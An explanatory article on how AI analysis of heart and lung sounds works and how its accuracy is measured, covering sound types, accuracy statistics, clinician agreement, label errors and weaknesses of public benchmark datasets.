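# Validating AI Analysis of Lung and Heart Sounds for Clinical Use

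## How the tools work and how their accuracy is measured

Auscultation means listening to the heart, lungs or other organs, usually with a stethoscope. René Laennec made the first stethoscope in 1816 from a rolled-up sheet of paper (van der Harst and Nathoe, 2025, *Transforming cardiology with AI*). A digital stethoscope converts these sounds into an electronic signal that a clinician can store, replay and share, and that software can analyse.

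Most products now in use fall into three types. Murmur detectors analyse heart sounds and flag murmurs that suggest a structural fault. Reduced-ejection-fraction detectors estimate whether the heart's main pumping chamber is weak, usually using an electrocardiogram (ECG) as well. Wheeze and crackle detectors analyse lung sounds, either for clinicians or for patients and parents at home.

### Lung sounds

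Air moving through healthy lungs makes a soft, low-pitched sound, mostly while the person breathes in. The sound is louder and harsher over the windpipe, and clinicians treat that harsher sound as abnormal if they hear it elsewhere on the chest. StatPearls, an online medical reference, sorts the extra sounds of diseased lungs by length and pitch. A wheeze is a continuous musical sound made when narrowed airways flutter, as in asthma. Rhonchi arise in the same way but have a lower pitch because the narrowing is in larger airways. Crackles are short, separate pops that occur mostly on the in-breath, when small airways snap open.

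*Deep learning-based lung sound analysis for intelligent stethoscope* distinguishes fine crackles from coarse ones. Fine crackles last about 5 milliseconds, have a frequency of around 650 hertz, and occur in pneumonia and lung fibrosis. Coarse crackles last about 15 milliseconds, have a frequency of around 350 hertz, and occur in chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and in bronchiectasis, a permanent widening of the airways. Heart failure can also cause crackles, because fluid backs up into the lungs. Listeners sometimes mistake a pleural rub, the grating of inflamed lung linings, for crackles.

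Definitions of a wheeze differ in how long the sound must last. StatPearls defines continuous sounds, which include wheezes, as longer than 250 milliseconds. In *A machine learning approach to the development and prospective evaluation* of a lung sound model for children, specialists in Seoul counted any musical sound longer than 80 milliseconds as a wheeze. A musical sound of 150 milliseconds is a wheeze under the Seoul rule but too short under the StatPearls rule, so a tool's measured accuracy can depend on which rule its labellers followed.

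Crackles, wheezes and rhonchi each have several possible causes, and a clinician has to interpret them together with their location, the rest of the examination and the recording conditions (Xia, Su and colleagues, 2026, *Longitudinal Multimodal Assessment in Severe Pneumonia*).

### Heart sounds and murmurs

The heart has two upper chambers, the atria, and two lower ones, the ventricles, with four valves that keep blood moving in one direction. Each beat normally produces two sounds. The first, S1, comes from the mitral and tricuspid valves closing as the ventricles start to contract (systole). The second, S2, comes from the aortic and pulmonary valves closing as the ventricles start to relax (diastole). Some hearts also produce a low-pitched third or fourth sound. According to *The electronic stethoscope*, a third sound is normal up to the age of about 35 to 40. After that it is usually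 abnormal and associated with ventricles that are overloaded or work poorly. A fourth sound can be a sign of heart failure.

A murmur is the sound of turbulent blood flow. Its timing, pitch, shape and position on the chest all help to identify the cause. Oliveira, Renna and colleagues (2022), in *The CirCor DigiScope Dataset*, describe typical patterns for the common valve faults:

| Valve fault | What happens to the blood | Murmur | Where it is loudest |
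|---|---|---|---|
| Aortic stenosis | A narrow valve obstructs flow out of the left ventricle | Systolic, harsh, swelling and then fading | Upper right edge of the breastbone |
| Aortic regurgitation | Blood leaks back into the left ventricle | Diastolic, blowing, fading | Lower left edge of the breastbone |
| Mitral stenosis | A narrow valve obstructs flow into the left ventricle | Diastolic | Apex (lower left chest) |
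| Mitral regurgitation | Blood leaks back into the left atrium | Systolic | Apex |

An operator who records at only one site may therefore miss a murmur that is plain a few centimetres away.

Holes between the chambers and other heart defects present at birth also cause murmurs, but healthy hearts can have murmurs too, which are called innocent. The *Position Statement on Indications of Echocardiography in Adults* (2019) reports that between 5% and 52% of people have a murmur. It describes innocent murmurs as short and soft, audible at the left edge of the breastbone, with a normal second heart sound. Most murmurs in children beyond the newborn period are innocent, according to *Heart Murmurs in Children*. The most common innocent murmur of childhood is Still's murmur, which primary care doctors often find difficult to recognise. A detector that flags every murmur would send many healthy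 children for tests, so manufacturers try to make detectors that identify the murmurs caused by structural disease.

### From the chest to a yes-or-no answer

A digital stethoscope picks up sound from the chest with a microphone or a piezoelectric sensor, which produces a voltage when it vibrates. A converter measures the voltage thousands of times a second. This sampling rate must be at least twice the highest frequency of interest. Oliveira and colleagues place the useful content of heart sounds below 1,000 hertz, so 2,000 to 4,000 measurements a second are enough. Some lung and windpipe sounds reach higher frequencies and need faster sampling.

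A band-pass filter removes frequencies outside a chosen range, and this step alone can change the results. Xia and colleagues cite a test on 701 recordings from intensive care in which such a filter raised the AUC from 0.75 to 0.80. The AUC measures how well a tool ranks abnormal recordings above normal ones. Other noise-removal methods brought no improvement.

The next step is a quality check. The FDA (2025), the US regulator of medical devices, describes one in its clearance file for EFAST, a murmur detector from Eko Health. One classifier checks whether the recording contains heart sounds good enough to analyse, and a separate classifier then checks only the good recordings for murmurs. Rejected recordings get no murmur result, so a study that leaves them out will report a higher success rate than one that counts them as failures.

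Many heart sound tools then locate S1 and S2 to tell systole from diastole and cut the recording into single beats. The software converts each beat into a spectrogram, which plots time on the horizontal axis and frequency on the vertical axis, and shows loudness as brightness. A wheeze appears as a long horizontal band and a crackle as a thin vertical streak. A systolic murmur fills the gap between S1 and S2.

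A neural network that works on images can then classify the sound from its spectrogram. *StethAid*, an account of a digital auscultation platform for children, describes a small network whose three convolutional layers slide small filters across the spectrogram to detect local shapes. Two layers of 64 units each combine the filters' responses, and a final unit turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. During training, software compares the network's score for each labelled example with the correct label and adjusts the network's numerical weights to reduce the error. The StethAid team had collected 470 recordings, 265 of Still's murmur and 205 of murmurs from heart disease. Every recording contained a murmur, so a network trained on that set has no basis for scoring a heart without one.

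*Automated analysis of heart sound signals in screening for structural heart disease* reports that a Finnish group adapted a speech model to heart sounds and used 10-second recordings from four sites on the chest.

Someone must choose a threshold to turn the score into an answer. The tool reports "murmur" for scores above the threshold and "no murmur" for scores below it. A score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of disease only if the developers have checked the scores against how often disease was found, which is called calibration.

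### Where the electrocardiogram comes in

Some digital stethoscopes also record an ECG, the trace of the heart's electrical activity. The Eko CORE 500, for example, has three electrodes around the diaphragm, the part that touches the chest. EFAST uses the two signals mostly for separate purposes. Its murmur classifier analyzes the heart sounds, and another classifier uses the ECG to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm.

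Eko's low-ejection-fraction tool, ELEFT, depends much more on the ECG. Ejection fraction is the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat, and 40% or less counts as reduced. The comparison table in the tool's FDA file, republished by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, lists a single-lead ECG as an input and adds heart sounds "when available". The tool gives no result when the ECG is poor, and 307 of 3,456 recordings were left out of the accuracy analysis for this reason. It raised more false alarms in people with pacemakers or conduction disorders, which alter the shape of the ECG. The older product that Eko compared it with to gain FDA clearance analysed only the ECG.

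This pattern suggests, but doesn't prove, that much of the accuracy comes from the ECG. The accuracy study used paired ECG and sound recordings. To separate their contributions, a study would have to compare the same patients' results with and without the sound.

An ECG can carry the information because a faulty valve overloads the heart with pressure or volume. Over time the chambers thicken or stretch, and this changes the ECG, as *Artificial intelligence in valvular heart disease* (Theriault-Lauzier, Suc and colleagues, 2025) explains. The paper also describes a model that combined a 12-lead ECG with sounds from three chest sites, in which the contribution of each signal varied by disease. A result that rests on the ECG may serve a patient well, but it is weak evidence that heart sounds reveal a failing ventricle.

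### Three different claims

A manufacturer may claim that its tool detects a sound, detects a disease, or helps patients. These claims need different studies. The two detection claims also need different reference standards, which are the tests or judgements treated as the truth.

The usual reference standard for whether a sound is present is the judgment of a group of expert listeners. The Seoul researchers kept a clip only if both labelling physicians agreed on it. Eko's cardiologists could not agree on 259 of the 2,460 recordings in the EFAST test set, about one in ten, and the company excluded those from the analysis. Excluding disputed recordings makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes many of the hard cases. The resulting accuracy applies to recordings on which experts agree, while clinics will also use the tool on doubtful ones.

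To show that a tool detects disease, researchers need to compare its results with a test that does not rely on hearing. For valve disease and ejection fraction, that test is usually echocardiography, an ultrasound scan of the heart. For pneumonia, it may be a chest X-ray or a CT scan. In the ELEFT study, every participant had an echocardiogram within seven days of the recording.

A tool can identify sounds accurately and still be poor at detecting disease. *A recurrent neural network and parallel hidden Markov model algorithm* describes the winning entry in the 2022 PhysioNet challenge, an open competition on heart recordings. The model detected murmurs with a sensitivity of 92.7%, but it did worse at identifying patients with an abnormal clinical outcome, because many of them had no audible sign of disease. Lung sounds have similar limits. Xia and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which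 auscultation detected only about 37% of acute lung disease in adults. In another study they cite, of children with danger signs of severe illness, no category of lung sound independently predicted pneumonia on X-ray, so a tool that reproduced those categories perfectly would have had the same limitation.

Some studies combine the two standards. The reference standard for EFAST uses both the cardiologists' labels and an echocardiogram to identify a "structural murmur". If a case requires both an audible murmur and an abnormal scan, a patient with silent valve disease does not count as a miss. The Finnish developers likewise excluded recordings of heart defects without murmurs from their training data. Sensitivity for structural murmurs can therefore be much higher than sensitivity for structural heart disease, so readers need to check which one a study measured.

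Showing that a tool helps patients requires comparing people whose clinicians have the tool with people whose clinicians don't, preferably with random assignment. The outcome should matter to patients, such as earlier treatment, fewer admissions or longer survival. Xia and colleagues call reproducible measurement, added information and better decisions or outcomes "separate evidential requirements". Their review includes an example from a related technology, electrical impedance tomography, which tracks the movement of air in the lungs through a belt of electrodes. Comparisons with CT support its measurements. However, in a trial of 190 adults with acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure, 55.9% died within 28 days when doctors used it to set the ventilator pressure, against 52.6% when they used a standard table. The difference was not statistically significant,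 and the trial stopped early because a benefit looked unlikely.

### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive values

Most accuracy measures come from a table with two rows and two columns. In this invented example, 1,000 people use a valve disease detector and 100 of them have the disease.

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags | 80 true positives (TP) | 90 false positives (FP) | 170 |
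| Tool does not flag | 20 false negatives (FN) | 810 true negatives (TN) | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

- Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the tool flags: TP / (TP + FN) = 80 / 100 = 80%.
- Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it leaves unflagged: TN / (TN + FP) = 810 / 900 = 90%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease: TP / (TP + FP) = 80 / 170 = 47%.
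- Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged people who are free of it: TN / (TN + FN) = 810 / 830 = 98%.

Sensitivity and specificity describe how the tool performs among people whose condition is already known. A clinician has only the tool's result, and so needs the predictive values, which depend on how common the disease is. Overall accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, can easily mislead. In this example it is 89%, but a tool that never flagged anyone would score 90%, because 90% of the people do not have the disease.

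Likelihood ratios express how much a result should change a clinician's estimate of the chance of disease. For a tool with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the positive ratio is sensitivity / (1 − specificity) = 0.80 / 0.10 = 8, and the negative ratio is (1 − sensitivity) / specificity = 0.20 / 0.90 = 0.22. The clinician multiplies the odds of disease before the test by the ratio to get the odds after it. *Proposing the ValvUS approach* (Accorsi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes ratios above 10 or below 0.1 as the most likely to change a diagnosis. For aortic stenosis, it gives any systolic murmur a positive ratio of only 2.6, which would raise a 10% chance of disease to about 22%.

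All these figures are estimates from a sample. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. For ELEFT, the interval is 69.4% to 79.6% for sensitivity and 75.9% to 79.0% for specificity. The specificity interval is narrower because the test set included 341 people with a low ejection fraction and about nine times as many without, and specificity is calculated from the larger group.

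A tool's measured accuracy also depends on whether a study counts recordings or people. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 10% of normal recordings, and a clinic records four sites per patient and refers anyone with at least one flag. If the errors were independent, the clinic would refer 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34% of healthy patients. Errors in the same patient tend to occur together, so the real figure would be lower, but it would still exceed 10%.

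### Thresholds and the AUC

Lowering the threshold makes a tool flag more people, which raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots sensitivity against 1 − specificity for every possible threshold. The area under this curve (AUC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 corresponds to chance, and 1 to perfect ranking.

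A clinic cannot work out from the AUC alone how many patients a tool will miss, because that depends on the threshold. Suppose a hypothetical tool's scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for people with the disease and one for people without. If the centres lie d standard deviations apart, then AUC = Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.90 corresponds to d = 1.81. At this AUC, a strict threshold gives 57% sensitivity and 95% specificity, a middle one gives 82% for both, and a lenient one gives 94% sensitivity and 60% specificity. Among the 1,000 people in the table, the strict threshold would find 57 of the 100 cases with 45 false alarms, and the lenient one would find 94 with 360 false alarms. Two tools can also have the same AUC but ROC curves that cross, so that each is better at some thresholds.

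A single pair of sensitivity and specificity figures depends partly on the threshold chosen. On the same test set, EFAST had a sensitivity of 83.4% and a specificity of 86.0%, while Eko's earlier murmur software had 85.8% and 84.5%. A slightly stricter threshold for EFAST could produce that difference even if both programs were equally good at telling the two groups apart.

### Kappa

When two doctors label the same recordings, neither of them is the truth, and the question is how far they agree. Raw agreement flatters them, because two people who rarely report crackles will agree on most recordings by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

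κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Kappa equals (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Suppose two doctors each hear crackles in 20 of 100 recordings. They agree that crackles are present in 10 and absent in 70, so Pₒ is 0.80. Pₑ is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, so kappa is 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38. Researchers use the same formula to compare a tool with a doctor.

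Kappa tends to fall when a finding is very rare or very common, even if the doctors listen just as carefully. Some studies therefore report a prevalence-adjusted kappa, which for a yes-or-no label sets chance agreement at one half and so equals 2Pₒ − 1. In a study cited by Xia and colleagues, listeners to children's lung recordings agreed 74.9% of the time on whether any abnormal sound was present, which gives an adjusted kappa of 0.50. The two doctors in the invented example would score 0.60 on the adjusted measure and 0.38 on the ordinary one. Kappas from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same version.

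## Agreement studies: how consistently clinicians hear the same sounds

Clinicians are the standard of comparison for sound analysis software, and in many studies they also supply the reference labels. When two careful listeners disagree about whether a recording contains a crackle, one of them is wrong, and such errors distort the score of any tool tested against their labels. A tool's agreement with clinicians therefore means little unless we also know how well clinicians agree with each other.

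### Rare sounds in a general population

Aviles-Solis, Jácome and colleagues (2019), in *Prevalence and clinical associations of wheezes and crackles in the general population*, recorded six places on the chest in each of 4,033 adults aged 40 or over from Tromsø, Norway, for a total of 24,198 recordings of 15 seconds each. Two observers independently listened to every recording with its spectrogram on the screen, and noted wheezes and crackles separately for the in-breath and the out-breath. They agreed on whether there was a wheeze on the in-breath in 98.7% of recordings, but kappa was only 0.43.

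Rearranging the formula for kappa explains the gap:

1 − Pₑ = (1 − Pₒ) / (1 − κ) = 0.013 / 0.57 ≈ 0.023

Chance agreement was therefore about 97.7%. Two people who each ticked "inspiratory wheeze" for a random 1.15% of the recordings would have agreed that often.

If the two observers used the inspiratory wheeze label equally often, each marked about 280 recordings, and both marked the same recording about 120 times. So when one observer heard an inspiratory wheeze, the other also heard it in roughly 44% of cases. The same calculation for expiratory crackles, where agreement was 98.5% and kappa 0.20, gives about 21%. A buyer who reads that a tool "agrees with experts in 98% of recordings" should ask how often the tool reports a sound when an expert hears it, because a tool that never reported the sound would have nearly the same overall agreement.

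### Children with pneumonia

Abnormal sounds, crying and blocked noses are all much more common in sick children. The adjusted kappa of 0.50 that Xia and colleagues cite comes from recordings made in PERCH, a study of severe childhood pneumonia in Africa and Asia. *Listening panel agreement and characteristics of lung sounds digitally recorded from children* (McCollum, Park and colleagues, 2017) describes the panel that judged them. Eight doctors with long experience of treating such children agreed on definitions and practised on more than 100 reference recordings. For each child, two of the doctors, picked at random, listened to recordings from eight chest positions, and each gave one verdict for the whole examination. The agreement figures cover the 709 children with pneumonia whose recordings both listeners could interpret. They exclude another 83 whose recordings at least one listener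 could not interpret.

The table sets the two studies side by side. The adjusted kappas for Tromsø are calculated here from the raw agreement.

| Study and sound | Raw agreement | Ordinary kappa | Adjusted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tromsø, inspiratory wheezes | 98.7% | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Tromsø, expiratory wheezes | 96.2% | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Tromsø, inspiratory crackles | 96.5% | 0.46 | 0.93 |
| Tromsø, expiratory crackles | 98.5% | 0.20 | 0.97 |
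| PERCH, any crackle or wheeze | 74.9% | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| PERCH, crackles | 70.6% | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| PERCH, wheezes | 72.6% | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The adjusted kappa sets chance agreement at 50% however rare the sound is. It therefore hardly changes the PERCH figures, because about half the children had each finding, but it raises the Tromsø figures to near-perfect scores. Comparing the published 0.50 from PERCH with the published 0.43 from Tromsø means comparing an adjusted kappa with an ordinary one. The ordinary kappas from both studies are a fairer comparison, and they are close. But they can't be used to judge which group of listeners was more consistent, because each PERCH rating covers a sick child's whole chest, while each Tromsø rating covers one spot on a mostly healthy adult.

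Listeners sometimes disagree with their own earlier judgments. The PERCH team sent a sample of examinations back to the same doctor at least three months later, and in 81% of them the doctor gave the same answer as before on whether the chest was abnormal. Sounds from the nose and throat also roughly doubled the odds that two listeners would disagree, and intermittent crying raised the odds by about half.

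Clinicians can also reach different conclusions from a recording than from a bedside examination. Park, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *Digitally recorded and remotely classified lung auscultation compared with conventional stethoscope classifications*, compared the panel's classifications with those of clinicians who had examined the same children with ordinary stethoscopes. In 383 children who had both examinations within two hours, the adjusted kappa was 0.50 for any abnormal sound but only 0.27 for wheeze. In a wider group of 737 children, the bedside clinicians reported wheeze in 34% and crackles in 65%, while the panel reported wheeze in 50% and crackles in 39%. The bedside clinicians could see the child, while the panel had filtered recordings that it could replay. It isn't clear who was right, but a tool that reproduced the panel's labels exactly would report wheeze much more often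 than the bedside clinicians did.

### Spectrograms, experience and vocabulary

Spectrograms seem to help listeners agree, mainly on crackles. In *The use of spectrograms improves the classification of wheezes and crackles*, Aviles-Solis, Storvoll and colleagues (2020) played 30 recordings to 23 medical students, first as sound alone and then, after a 20-minute break, in a new order with spectrograms. The students' average kappa with four experts, who had already labelled the recordings, rose from 0.38 to 0.56 for crackles and from 0.56 to 0.68 for wheezes. Agreement among the students rose from 0.22 to 0.40 for crackles, while the change for wheezes, from 0.51 to 0.56, could easily be due to chance. Spectrograms may help more with crackles because crackles are so short that they are easy to miss by ear.

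Every student did the sound-only session first, so practice could account for part of the gain. Individually, only one student improved by a statistically significant amount for wheezes, and two did for crackles. Still, if spectrograms do help, the Tromsø kappas were measured under better conditions than a doctor with an ordinary stethoscope has.

Experts disagree too. In *International perception of lung sounds*, Aviles-Solis, Vanbelle and colleagues had seven groups of four raters classify 120 recordings with spectrograms. Kappa within a group ranged from 0.20 to 0.58 for crackles and from 0.09 to 0.97 for wheezes. In the group of experienced lung sound researchers, pairs of raters agreed about crackles in 86% of recordings on average. They reported crackles in 21% of recordings, so this agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.58. General practitioners (GPs) from Norway and Wales agreed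 with the researchers about as well as the researchers agreed with each other. Hospital lung specialists did somewhat worse than final-year students, though with four people in each group this may reflect the individuals more than their training.

Some of the variation came from terminology. The Russian GPs had learned a richer set of terms than "wheeze" and "crackle", and the Dutch GPs did not know how to classify the sounds they call rhonchi. Hafke-Dys, Bręborowicz and colleagues (2019) found the same problem on a larger scale in *The accuracy of lung auscultation in the practice of physicians*. They asked 185 Polish doctors and students to describe 24 sounds using a long list of traditional terms, including fine, medium and coarse crackles and "crepitus". Eight specialists had chosen the sounds because none of them doubted the labels. Even so, 59% of answers contained none of the correct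 terms, and lung specialists, the best group, got 48% wrong. Errors fell to about 50% when the researchers merged the terms into broad classes, and to 30% for wheezes. Some of the researchers worked for StethoMe, which sells a stethoscope with automatic sound analysis and so has an interest in showing that doctors hear badly. The long answer list also made the test harder than most clinical decisions.

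Agreement may be weakest in some of the patients home monitoring is meant for. In *Lung Auscultation Using the Smartphone* (Ferreira-Cardoso, Jácome and colleagues, 2021), two annotators reached a kappa of 0.66 over all usable recordings, but only 0.38 in people with asthma and 0.41 in people with cystic fibrosis. The rarity of abnormal sounds probably explains some of the drop, since clinicians with stethoscopes had heard none in the asthma group.

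*Usefulness of lung sound data collection using Skeeper SM-300® device* reported better results. Three raters listened to electronic recordings, and each reached a kappa above 0.80 with a coordinator's classification. The raters chose from four broad categories, and about 40% of the recordings were abnormal. Crackles were again the hardest sound to recognise, with raters identifying 77% to 81% of them.

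### Murmurs

The pattern is similar for heart murmurs. In *Interrater and intrarater agreement on heart murmurs*, Andersen, Davidsen and colleagues (2023) tested 17 GPs, eight cardiologists and eight medical students. When raters heard the same sounds again, they gave the same answer about whether a murmur was present 83% of the time on average. The median kappa was 0.64, but individuals ranged from 0.09, which is barely better than chance, to 0.86. Loud murmurs, more than five years of practice and training in cardiology each more than doubled the odds of agreeing with the reference classification.

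Deciding whether a murmur is innocent is harder than hearing it. *Cardiac Auscultatory Skills of Academic Family Physicians* compared family doctors' judgments with a paediatric cardiologist's in 715 children. The cardiologist agreed with 84% of the murmurs the family doctors called innocent, but with only 19 of the 54 they called pathological. Both judgments came from listening, so the results don't show how many of the 54 children had heart disease.

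### How accurate ordinary auscultation is

Agreement only limits how accurate listeners can be, and their accuracy has to be measured against another test. The 37% sensitivity for acute lung disease that Xia and colleagues cite comes from Arts, Lim and colleagues (2020), in *The diagnostic accuracy of lung auscultation in adult patients*, who pooled 34 studies with 14,814 patients. Specificity was 89%. The average hides large differences between conditions:

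| Condition | Studies | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 6 | 46% | 67% | 1.4 |
| Air or blood around the lung after injury | 5 | 70% | 99% | 58 |
| Obstructive lung disease (asthma, COPD) | 12 | 30% | 90% | 3.0 |
| Pneumonia | 11 | 33% | 87% | 2.6 |
| All | 34 | 37% | 89% | 3.2 |

Based on the pooled figures, an abnormal sound raises a 10% chance of disease to about 26%. A normal examination lowers it only to about 7%, so it does little to rule out disease.

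The six heart failure studies tested breathless patients in emergency departments, and in two of them the listeners were research assistants. The pneumonia studies compared listening with chest X-rays, which can themselves miss pneumonia. Several of the primary studies recruited their patients in the 1980s. Results varied far more between studies than chance would explain, and Arts and colleagues also found signs that studies with less favourable results had gone unpublished. The 37% figure suggests that listening with a stethoscope misses a lot, but a hospital should not use it as the benchmark for a new tool. To set a benchmark, it needs clinicians and software tested on the same patients.

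Later evidence from intensive care likewise shows that lungs can sound normal when they contain fluid. In *Should the ultrasound probe replace your stethoscope?*, lung ultrasound found fluid in the lungs of 307 out of 926 critically ill patients, and 156 of those 307 had sounded normal. Abnormal sounds are also common without disease. In the Tromsø survey, 23% of people who reported no relevant illness and did not currently smoke had wheezes or crackles somewhere on the chest.

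For valve disease, the largest study in a general population again comes from Tromsø. Davidsen, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Heart murmurs in the general population*, had GPs classify heart recordings from 2,082 adults who also had an echocardiogram on the same day. The scans showed significant valve disease, defined as at least mild aortic stenosis or at least moderate regurgitation, in 392 people. The GPs had heard a murmur in 139 of them, a sensitivity of 35.5%, and specificity was 79%. They heard a murmur in all 45 people with aortic stenosis, but in only 43% of those with aortic regurgitation and 29% of those with mitral regurgitation. *Algorithm for predicting valvular heart disease from heart sounds*, which draws on the same survey, gives 47 out of 51 for aortic stenosis, so the 100% detection rate is probably slightly too high.

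The two GPs who did most of the rating had worked through more than 8,000 recordings by the end, which is practice few GPs have had, and they could look at spectrograms when in doubt. But they could not move the stethoscope or ask the patient to lean forward. In an earlier English study that Davidsen and colleagues cite, two experienced GPs examined 251 people over 65 in person. Their sensitivity for significant valve disease was 44% and their specificity 69%, which gives a positive likelihood ratio of only 1.4. These participants had no symptoms, so the figures apply to screening, and a murmur may mean more in a breathless patient.

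### What unreliable labels do to a tool

Suppose 100 of 1,000 recordings truly contain crackles, and the reference standard is one listener with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The listener labels 125 recordings as containing crackles, 80 correctly and 45 incorrectly. Suppose we then test two tools against those labels, one that identifies crackles perfectly and one that copies the listener's labels, including the mistakes.

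| | Perfect tool | Copy of the listener |
|---|---|---|
| Measured sensitivity | 80 / 125 = 64% | 100% |
| Measured specificity | 855 / 875 = 98% | 100% |
| True sensitivity | 100% | 80% |
| True specificity | 100% | 95% |

The study would rank the worse tool first. It would count 45 of the perfect tool's correct negative results as missed crackles, and 20 of its correct detections as false alarms. The error grows when crackles are rarer. If only 20 of the 1,000 recordings contained crackles, the same listener would label 16 of them and 49 others as having crackles, and the perfect tool's measured sensitivity would fall to 16 / 65, or 25%.

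The two murmur annotators in the *Algorithm for predicting valvular heart disease from heart sounds* study agreed in 94.2% of recordings, with a kappa of 0.72, which is good for this field. When the researchers used one annotator's murmur grades to predict which recordings the other would grade 2 or higher, the AUC was 0.933. Software that reproduced the first annotator's grades perfectly would also score 0.933 against the second. A tool that scores 0.93 against one expert may therefore be as good as another expert, while one that scores 0.99 may have learned that expert's habits. Studies can help readers interpret a tool's score by reporting how well a second expert does on the same recordings.

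The effect on training depends on whether the errors are random. Suppose they are, and let p be the true probability that a recording with certain acoustic features contains a crackle. The listener above would label such a recording positive with probability 0.80p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.75p. This rises with p, so a model trained on enough of these labels can still rank recordings correctly, and can even be more accurate than the listener. But its scores would not be true probabilities, because they would range from 0.05 to 0.80.

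That argument fails if the listener's mistakes depend on the sound. If doctors tend to mistake the sound of a blocked nose for a wheeze, the model learns to do the same, and more recordings labeled this way only reinforce the error. The PERCH results suggest that many errors are of this sort, since disagreement rose clearly with noise from the nose and throat. Test labels from the same panel would hide the problem, because the panel and the model would make the same mistake.

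### Getting better labels

The usual remedy is to use several listeners who don't know each other's answers or the patient's diagnosis. If three listeners are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority verdict is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 90% of the time. Listeners who share a misleading recording or the same training don't err independently, so the real gain is smaller. Blinding can also fail. In the smartphone study, the specialist who settled disagreements had helped recruit the patients.

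PERCH arbitrated disagreements by sending the recordings to a third listener, and then to a pair of doctors if needed. In the Tromsø lung study, the observers discussed disagreements with a third observer, and then two pairs of researchers re-examined every recording with an abnormal label. They removed the wheeze label from 224 of 1,257 recordings and the crackle label from 174 of 894, nearly a fifth in each case, even though an earlier round had ended in consensus. This last check covered only recordings already marked abnormal, so nobody looked again for crackles that both original observers had missed. A new panel could estimate how often that happens by relabeling a random sample of the "normal" recordings.

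An agreed vocabulary removes disagreements that are only about words. Broad classes such as "crackle" and "wheeze" are safer for a reference standard, but they lose distinctions that can matter, such as the one between fine and coarse crackles. Some disagreement remains even when clinicians share definitions. The PERCH doctors wrote theirs together, trained on them, and still disagreed about one child in four.

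A physical test such as echocardiography or CT doesn't depend on listeners, but it can't show whether a sound was present. A tool that correctly reports a crackle in a healthy 70-year-old will be marked wrong if the scan is the reference standard. Developers of tools that only recognise sounds therefore still need listeners. The most informative studies use both standards on the same patients and report the results separately.

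## Benchmark tests on public recordings

Most published accuracy figures for lung and heart sound software come from benchmarks, which are public collections of labelled recordings. Developers train a model on one part of a collection, the training set, and measure its performance on the rest, the test set. This is cheap and lets different groups compare methods on the same sounds. However, the labels usually come from listeners, who make mistakes, and benchmarks have other weaknesses that can make a poor model look excellent.

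### The ICBHI and SPRSound collections

The standard benchmark for lung sounds is the ICBHI 2017 database, named after the biomedical informatics conference that ran a challenge on it. It contains 920 recordings from 126 people, about 5.5 hours of sound, made with four devices at seven positions on the chest and windpipe. The participants were between 3 months and 93 years old, according to Fraihi, Karrakchou and Ghogho (2025), in *Improving Deep Learning-based Respiratory Sound Analysis with Frequency Selection and Attention Mechanism*. Dietrich, McShannon and Rzepka (2026), in *Evaluating few-shot prompting for spectrogram-based lung sound classification*, count 49 children, 54 people aged 65 or over and only 22 working-age adults.

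Annotators divided the recordings into 6,898 breathing cycles, each consisting of one breath in and one breath out, and gave every cycle one of four labels. The official split assigns about 60% of the data to training. *Adversarial Fine-tuning using Generated Respiratory Sound to Address Class Imbalance* (2023) lists the numbers:

| Label | Training cycles | Test cycles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
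| Normal | 2,063 | 1,579 | 3,642 |
| Crackle | 1,215 | 649 | 1,864 |
| Wheeze | 501 | 385 | 886 |
| Both | 363 | 143 | 506 |
| All | 4,142 | 2,756 | 6,898 |

The ICBHI score is the mean of specificity and sensitivity. For sensitivity, an abnormal cycle counts as correct only if the model gives it exactly the right label, so a wheeze labelled "crackle" is a miss. A model that called every cycle normal would have a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of 0%, and would score 50%, so a score of 65% is only 15 points above that baseline. Some papers also give a two-class score, which only requires the model to tell normal from abnormal.

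The score weights sensitivity and specificity equally, so it can favour a model that a clinic would not choose. Jeong and Kim (2026), in *PC-MCL*, compared two ways of labelling the same training data. The first gave 62% sensitivity and 59% specificity, and the second gave 52% and 79%. The second scored higher, 65.4% against 60.4%, but it missed or mislabelled more of the abnormal breaths.

SPRSound is a larger collection from Chinese children. Its 2022 release has 2,683 recordings from 292 children aged up to 16, in which annotators marked 9,089 sound events using seven labels, including fine and coarse crackles, rhonchi, and stridor (a harsh sound from a narrowed upper airway). Later releases made the collection much bigger. Li and Tu (2026), in *APRIL*, used 6,177 recordings and 23,193 events from the 2022 to 2025 releases, after dropping recordings without a reliable patient identifier.

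### Heart sound collections

The PhysioNet 2016 collection has 3,240 public heart recordings from six smaller databases. Each recording is labelled only "normal" or "abnormal", so a model trained on these labels cannot learn to distinguish aortic stenosis from a leaking mitral valve. The collection also has no patient identifiers, so researchers cannot ensure that no patient has recordings in both the training and test sets. Khan, Islam and Iqbal (2026), in *Strong Fused Performance Can Mask Branch Collapse in a Dual-View Heart-Sound Classifier*, found that all 301 recordings in the official validation set were also in the training release. Anyone who trained a model on the full release and reported its results on the validation set was testing it on its own training data.

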